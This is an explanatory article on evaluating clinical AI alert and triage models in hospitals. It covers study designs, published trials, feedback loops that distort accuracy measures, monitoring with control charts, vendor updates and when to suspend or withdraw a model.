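In the invented emergency department, suppose again that only 15 of the model's 135 alerts per 1,000 patients warn of sepsis before a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Staff respond to 9 of the 15, and 6 of those 9 patients get antibiotics at least an hour sooner. If the earlier dose saves one life for every 50 patients who get it, the department saves one life for about every 8,300 patients it sees, who trigger about 1,100 alerts. At five minutes an alert, staff work a little over 90 hours for each life saved,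 which most people would consider worthwhile.

A hospital that already works quickly has little to gain even from a very accurate model. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, which tested a sepsis alert with an AUROC of 0.93. With the alert, 68.4% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. The median time from triage to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the alert and 50 minutes without it.

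Staff may also stop reading alerts. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload as well as the model. Researchers rarely measure such effects. Only three of the 11 studies of sepsis models in the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* measured what happened to patients or their care once the alerts were live.

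### What each study design rules out

| Design | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise patients or wards to have the model or not | Systematic differences between the groups, and changes that affect the whole hospital | Chance, especially with few wards, and staff who work on both kinds of ward |
| Switch wards on in random order (stepped wedge) | Managers choosing the keenest wards first | A general trend, because more wards have the model in later months |
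| Compare patients just above and just below the threshold | Most differences between patients, since their scores are nearly the same | Says little about patients far from the threshold |
| Compare the hospital before and after | Fixed differences between hospitals | Anything else that changed at the same time |
| Compare patients whose alerts staff answered with the rest | Very little | Staff choose which alerts to answer |

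A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that plans to switch the model on everywhere but can't do it all at once. The SCREEN trial, described by Critical Care Reviews, introduced a sepsis alert to nine groups of wards in five hospitals over ten periods. Until a ward's turn came, the software produced alerts but hid them from staff. The alert used qSOFA, a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and confusion, so a hospital can test a simple rule the same way as a black-box model.

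Before-and-after studies are more convincing if they cover many months on each side of the change, because analysts can then see whether deaths were already falling. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* used this method, an interrupted time series, to study alerts in English hospitals.

Even a randomised trial tests a model only in combination with the hospital's response to it. In Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, the intervention group on an 85-bed heart ward had a screen showing each patient's changing risk, and the trial required no particular response. A hospital that plans to send a rapid-response team to every patient with a high score would be introducing an intervention that this trial did not test.

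### Randomised trials of alerts

The best evidence of benefit comes from CONCERN, a model that predicts patients' deterioration from nurses' records. Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and at unusual times. The software turns these patterns into an hourly risk score that the whole team can see, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains.

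The researchers randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Patients in the CONCERN units also went home sooner, which left less time for them to die in hospital. But Liu's summary of the trial on the website JournalFeed gives a hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), which largely allows for the shorter stays because it compares the rates of death among patients still in hospital.

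A model that repeats what one member of staff knows can still help if the others don't know it. The first Epic sepsis model was criticised because it performed no better than guessing once researchers discarded the scores that came after clinicians' first orders. CONCERN relies on clinicians' suspicion by design, so it might also have looked useless in a test that removed every sign of nurses' concern. Yet passing one nurse's worry on to the doctors seems to have saved lives.

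Two other trials suggest that alerts can work. The internal medicine review describes one with 598 septic emergency patients, in which the software also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 without it, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The trial tested the alert and the pharmacist's involvement together, so a hospital that installs only the alert can't assume it will get the same result. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality (2024)* reports a trial of 15,965 patients that met its main goal by warning doctors about patients whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death.

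One randomised triage trial reports a much larger effect, which is hard to believe. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports randomising 18,000 adults equally among AI-supported triage and two standard systems. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). If that is an ordinary unadjusted interval, its width implies that roughly 375 of the 6,000 Manchester patients, or about 6%, died in the department. That is far higher than the normal death rate in emergency departments. A hospital should wait for another trial to replicate this result before relying on it.

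Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied Epic's deterioration index at one academic hospital. They compared patients scoring just above the alert threshold with patients scoring just below it, who were nearly as ill but did not trigger an alert. The study covered 9,938 patients, and the intervention lowered the risk of a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. That is a large effect, but staff decide when to make calls and transfers. Fewer of them could mean that patients stayed well, or partly that staff who had already assessed a flagged patient saw less need to call the team.

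### TREWS and the patients whose alerts staff confirmed

TREWS, a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins, is often cited as a model that works. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Among these, patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed promptly were less likely to die than the rest.

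Nobody randomised the patients, though some accounts call this a trial. Staff decided whose alert to confirm, and how soon. Suppose 1,000 flagged patients have sepsis, 700 of them clear cases with a 10% risk of death and 300 puzzling ones with a 20% risk. Suppose also that confirming an alert has no effect on anybody, and that doctors promptly confirm 600 of the clear cases and 100 of the puzzling ones.

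| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert confirmed promptly | 700 | 80 | 11.4% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 300 | 50 | 16.7% |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by about five percentage points, even though it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for age, blood pressure and anything else in the chart, but the chart may not record that a doctor found the case puzzling. The bias could also run the other way, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The study is consistent with a real benefit but can't establish its size.

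The figures on how staff used TREWS are easier to interpret. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Staff recorded an assessment for 89% of them, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they assessed. The version at the hospital in that study alerted staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction appeared. Clinicians had asked for this, accepting later warnings in return for fewer false ones. Staff are more likely to act on an alert they believe. Scientific American reports that Suchi Saria, who led the work on TREWS, founded the company Bayesian Health, which developed the program further.

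*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a study of a hospital ward alert, shows a further problem with sorting patients by whether staff responded. Of 2,906 patients with alerts, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours. About 15 of these (1.06%) had an arrest, compared with about 31 (2.07%) of the other 1,497. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before staff arrived, would count among the 31. If eight of the 31 arrests happened this way, excluding them would lower the second rate to about 1.5% and halve the gap. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for a stepped-wedge trial of a similar alert. The trial design would avoid this problem.

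### Before-and-after results for sepsis

COMPOSER, another sepsis model, went live at two emergency departments that together treated 6,217 septic patients between January 2021 and April 2023. Physician's Weekly reports that in-hospital deaths among septic patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, which implies a starting death rate of about 11%.

A sepsis alert can lower that rate without saving anyone if it changes who is diagnosed with sepsis. Suppose 11 of 100 septic patients die, and a new alert leads doctors to diagnose and treat 20 milder cases they would have missed, all in patients who would have survived anyway. The rate falls from 11% to 9.2% (11 in 120), almost as large a drop as COMPOSER's. Nothing in the report suggests that this happened, but a hospital that repeats the comparison should also count deaths among all its emergency patients, because a change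 in diagnosis can't alter that total.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Pooling reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that many of the studies share. CONCERN provides stronger evidence than the pooled figure, but that evidence applies to CONCERN, not to the sepsis model a particular hospital has bought.

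### A triage tool in three emergency departments

The best-known study of a working triage model is by Andrew Taylor and colleagues, and *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, gives further results from it. The model uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and means of arrival to estimate the chances that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended level from 1 to 5 with a short explanation, and can accept or ignore it.

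Three US emergency departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses put patients they are unsure about in level 3, and those patients tend to wait longest. Nurses moved many visits out of level 3, mostly to the lower levels, whose patients can go through a fast track. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool.

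The number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed (22,769 before and 22,721 after), even though total visits rose by about 7,800. Either nurses gave lower levels to patients who would once have ranked higher, or most of the additional patients were only mildly ill. More mildly ill patients would shorten the median stay even if the software had no effect. This explanation is plausible because people were returning to hospitals at the time as the pandemic eased. Comparing 180 days with the next 180 also compares opposite halves of the year, though the staggered start dates may have partly offset this.

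To measure nurses' accuracy, a hospital has to count how many patients at each triage level later needed intensive care or emergency surgery, before and after the model was introduced. Patient flow doesn't measure this. The counts for levels 4 and 5 matter most, because a critically ill patient sent to the fast track may wait for a doctor who expects a minor injury.

Levin and colleagues also show how much a claim of financial benefit depends on assumptions about costs. Revenue rose by $15.4 million. The hospital's operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, but by only $0.9 million if each additional visit costs the average amount. Four of the eight authors work for Danaher or Radiometer, two diagnostics companies.

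### When preventing the event makes the model look worse

A model can appear to perform worse because it has helped patients. Suppose a deterioration model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900. Once the hospital switches the alerts on, staff prevent half of the 40 events, so only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate and the model looks less accurate.

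| | Alerts hidden | Alerts live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The alerts prevented 20 patients from deteriorating, but the audit counts those patients as false alarms. Every accuracy measure has therefore fallen, even though the model has not changed.

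A manager who sees only the right-hand column might withdraw the model, and the 20 events would return. Retraining could be equally harmful. The data would be misleading in the same way as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study, but here the model's own alerts would be the cause. The new version would learn that patients like those 100 have a 20% risk, so fewer of them would pass the threshold, and staff would stop treating those who fell below it.

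Tracking the unflagged patients helps clinicians tell success from a real decline in the model. Alerts rarely change these patients' care, so about 10 in 900 should still deteriorate. If that rises to 25 in 900, the model is probably missing more cases, unless the ward's patients have become sicker or the alerts have drawn nurses away from unflagged patients.

### When a poor prognosis proves itself

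The opposite problem arises when doctors use a poor prognosis to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

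The paper gives no patient counts, so these numbers are invented. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones.

| Alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

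Twenty more people die within six months, and the AUROC rises because their deaths make the two groups easier to tell apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found rises of more than 0.1 in simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects.

The meaning of a change in the AUROC has been worked out for a simplified setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature that doctors previously ignored, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

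| Earlier practice | Whom the hospital treats now | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row and the ward alert in the last. Most hospitals fit none of the rows exactly, because doctors already treat some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, and don't recommend it for evaluating new ones. I think it is mainly useful as a reminder to check how treatment changed before taking a higher AUROC as good news.

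A calibration check would reveal the radiotherapy error at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But a hospital that mistakes this gap for ordinary drift will retrain the model on the new outcomes. The updated model predicts 20% survival, is perfectly calibrated, has a higher AUROC than the original, and seems to confirm that treating these patients is futile.

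Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for the same setting, that a model well calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it has not improved any decision. Either no patient's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. A useful model should therefore show some miscalibration once it is in use.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such an error can persist after its cause is gone. Suppose a unit stops offering ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. If this group includes stem-cell transplant patients, they no longer get ECMO and more of them die. ECMO may improve over the years, but the unit won't find out whether it could now save these patients. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight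 in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This is sensible, but few uninfluenced outcomes are left once every doctor sees the score.

### A monitoring routine

Chang and colleagues found that 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported checking at least some models after switching them on, and 58% reported checking all or most. Another 18% of respondents didn't know. Hospitals most often made a special committee responsible for evaluation (66%), while 41% named IT staff, who are often the first to notice a broken data feed.

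A monitoring routine can begin with checks that need no outcomes at all:

| Check | How often | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, late or impossible inputs | Daily | A laboratory that changes its units | Wrong values that look normal |
| Share of patients flagged | Weekly | A failed data feed, a changed threshold | A model that flags the wrong patients at the usual rate |
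| Predicted against observed events | Monthly | Risks that are too high or too low | The reason, which may be successful treatment |
| Sensitivity and PPV, with a sample of charts | Monthly for sepsis, after years for cancer | Missed cases | Rare conditions |
| Treatments and deaths, flagged and unflagged | Quarterly | Care withheld or no benefit | Small effects |

A control chart shows when a figure has moved further than chance would normally take it. For a share p measured on n patients, the usual alarm limits are

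p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the invented department sees 1,000 patients a week and normally flags 13.5% of them. The square root is √(0.135 × 0.865 / 1,000), or 0.0108, so the limits are 10.3% and 16.7%. Staff investigate any week with fewer than 103 alerts or more than 167. Chance alone would cause this about once in seven years. Real weeks vary more because of influenza and holidays, so the hospital should check the limits against a year of its own data and widen them if harmless weeks often fall outside them.

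Sensitivity is harder to monitor because fewer patients have sepsis. With 50 cases a week and a usual sensitivity of 80%, the model should catch 40, and the alarm sounds at 31 or fewer. If sensitivity drops to 70%, the chance of an alarm in any given week is only 14%. Pooling four weeks gives 200 cases and an alarm at 143 or fewer, which raises the chance to about 70%. The pooled result isn't available until the four weeks are over, so a hospital could run both charts, the weekly one to detect sudden failures and the four-week one to detect slow decline.

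Every chart that uses outcomes has the weakness shown in the ward example. If PPV crosses its limit soon after the alerts go live, the hospital should look at treatment and deaths before concluding that the model is at fault. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning caregivers to work with or without the model as the best way to find out whether it helps. A hospital network could do this on a small scale by hiding the alerts on a few randomly chosen wards for the first year. Those wards would also supply outcomes that the alerts had not altered for any later retraining.

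### Each update is a new model

A vendor's update can change which patients the model flags without changing the number of alerts. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 135 of the same 1,000 patients, but only 100 patients are on both lists. A chart of alert counts won't show that 35 patients have lost their alert and 35 others have gained one.

For this reason, the hospital should run the new version silently beside the old one and repeat its local validation on the same patients. Reviewers can start with the 70 charts on which the versions disagree, since both versions give the same result on the other 930 at that threshold. If 12 of the 35 dropped patients had sepsis and only 5 of the 35 added ones did, the update made detection worse at this hospital, whatever its average effect elsewhere. After the switch, the control charts need new limits, and any audit of rare conditions has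 to restart.

In the United States, a maker can describe certain future changes to a model when it first seeks FDA authorisation, and then make them without a new FDA review each time. FDA calls this a predetermined change control plan. It lets the maker fix a known weakness quickly, but FDA agrees to the plan before the updated model exists, and no plan can show how that model will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that the monitoring FDA has in mind seems to focus on predictive performance, which would have missed the harm in their radiotherapy example.

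A buyer should ask to see the plan and write into the contract a notice period before each update, a version number on every score, and the right to go back to the old version if the new one fails.

### Incident reports and recalls

Other hospitals may find a fault first. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their devices, and the FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and anyone can report voluntarily.

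These reports are best at revealing visible faults, such as a score attached to the wrong patient or software that stops working. They often leave out missed cases, because nobody reports an alert that never came unless someone looks up the score afterwards. Software exempt from device regulation doesn't have to enter the system.

Recalls have a similar gap, because a maker can issue one only for a fault it knows about. A software recall often means that the maker sends out a correction while hospitals keep using the product. A study that counts recalls can show what kinds of faults makers find and how soon after launch they find them. It can't rank products by safety, because a maker that tests its models more thoroughly may well issue more recalls. A hospital should still read each notice on the day it arrives and check whether it applies to the version in use.

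### Raising the threshold, suspending, withdrawing

A hospital should write its grounds for action before the model goes live, when nobody yet has a reputation to protect.

| Action | Reasonable grounds |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Staff leave many alerts unanswered, but the inputs and the ranking of patients are sound |
| Suspend the same day | Scores go to the wrong patients, an important input fails, an unannounced version appears, or chart review confirms a fall in sensitivity |
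| Withdraw for good | The vendor can't correct the fault by a fixed date, a fair comparison finds no benefit, or a simple rule does as well |

Raising the threshold lowers the model's sensitivity but can increase the number of patients who get help. The invented department has 135 alerts, 40 of them for septic patients. Suppose staff have time to answer half the alerts, chosen more or less at random. They reach about 20 of the 40 septic patients. A higher threshold gives 85 alerts, 35 of them for septic patients. If staff answer 80% of these, they do about the same amount of work and reach 28 septic patients. This gain depends on staff answering a larger share of the shorter list, which the hospital can check within a few weeks.

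The senior doctor or nurse on duty should be able to suspend the model at any hour without a committee meeting. The committee can decide later whether to switch it back on. A fall in AUROC or PPV is a reason to investigate but not, by itself, to suspend the model, because successful treatment also lowers these measures.

The greatest danger on the day a model is suspended is that staff don't notice. If a sepsis model is switched off, they may take the absence of alerts to mean that no patient has sepsis. The hospital has to put a notice where the score normally appears, tell each shift, and review the patients whom the faulty version did not flag in the past day or two.

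When a model is switched off, staff also have to take over its work at once. For sepsis, nurses can score each patient's vital signs on paper at fixed times with a simple rule such as qSOFA. At triage, the nurse assigns the level alone, which is safe only if the department has kept nurses in practice at doing so. A skin clinic has to send every photograph to a dermatologist. In a breast service that uses scores to decide who gets a second reading, a second radiologist has to read every examination, and if there aren't enough radiologists, the result letters will go out late. A service that can't accept that delay should arrange the extra readers before it depends on the model.
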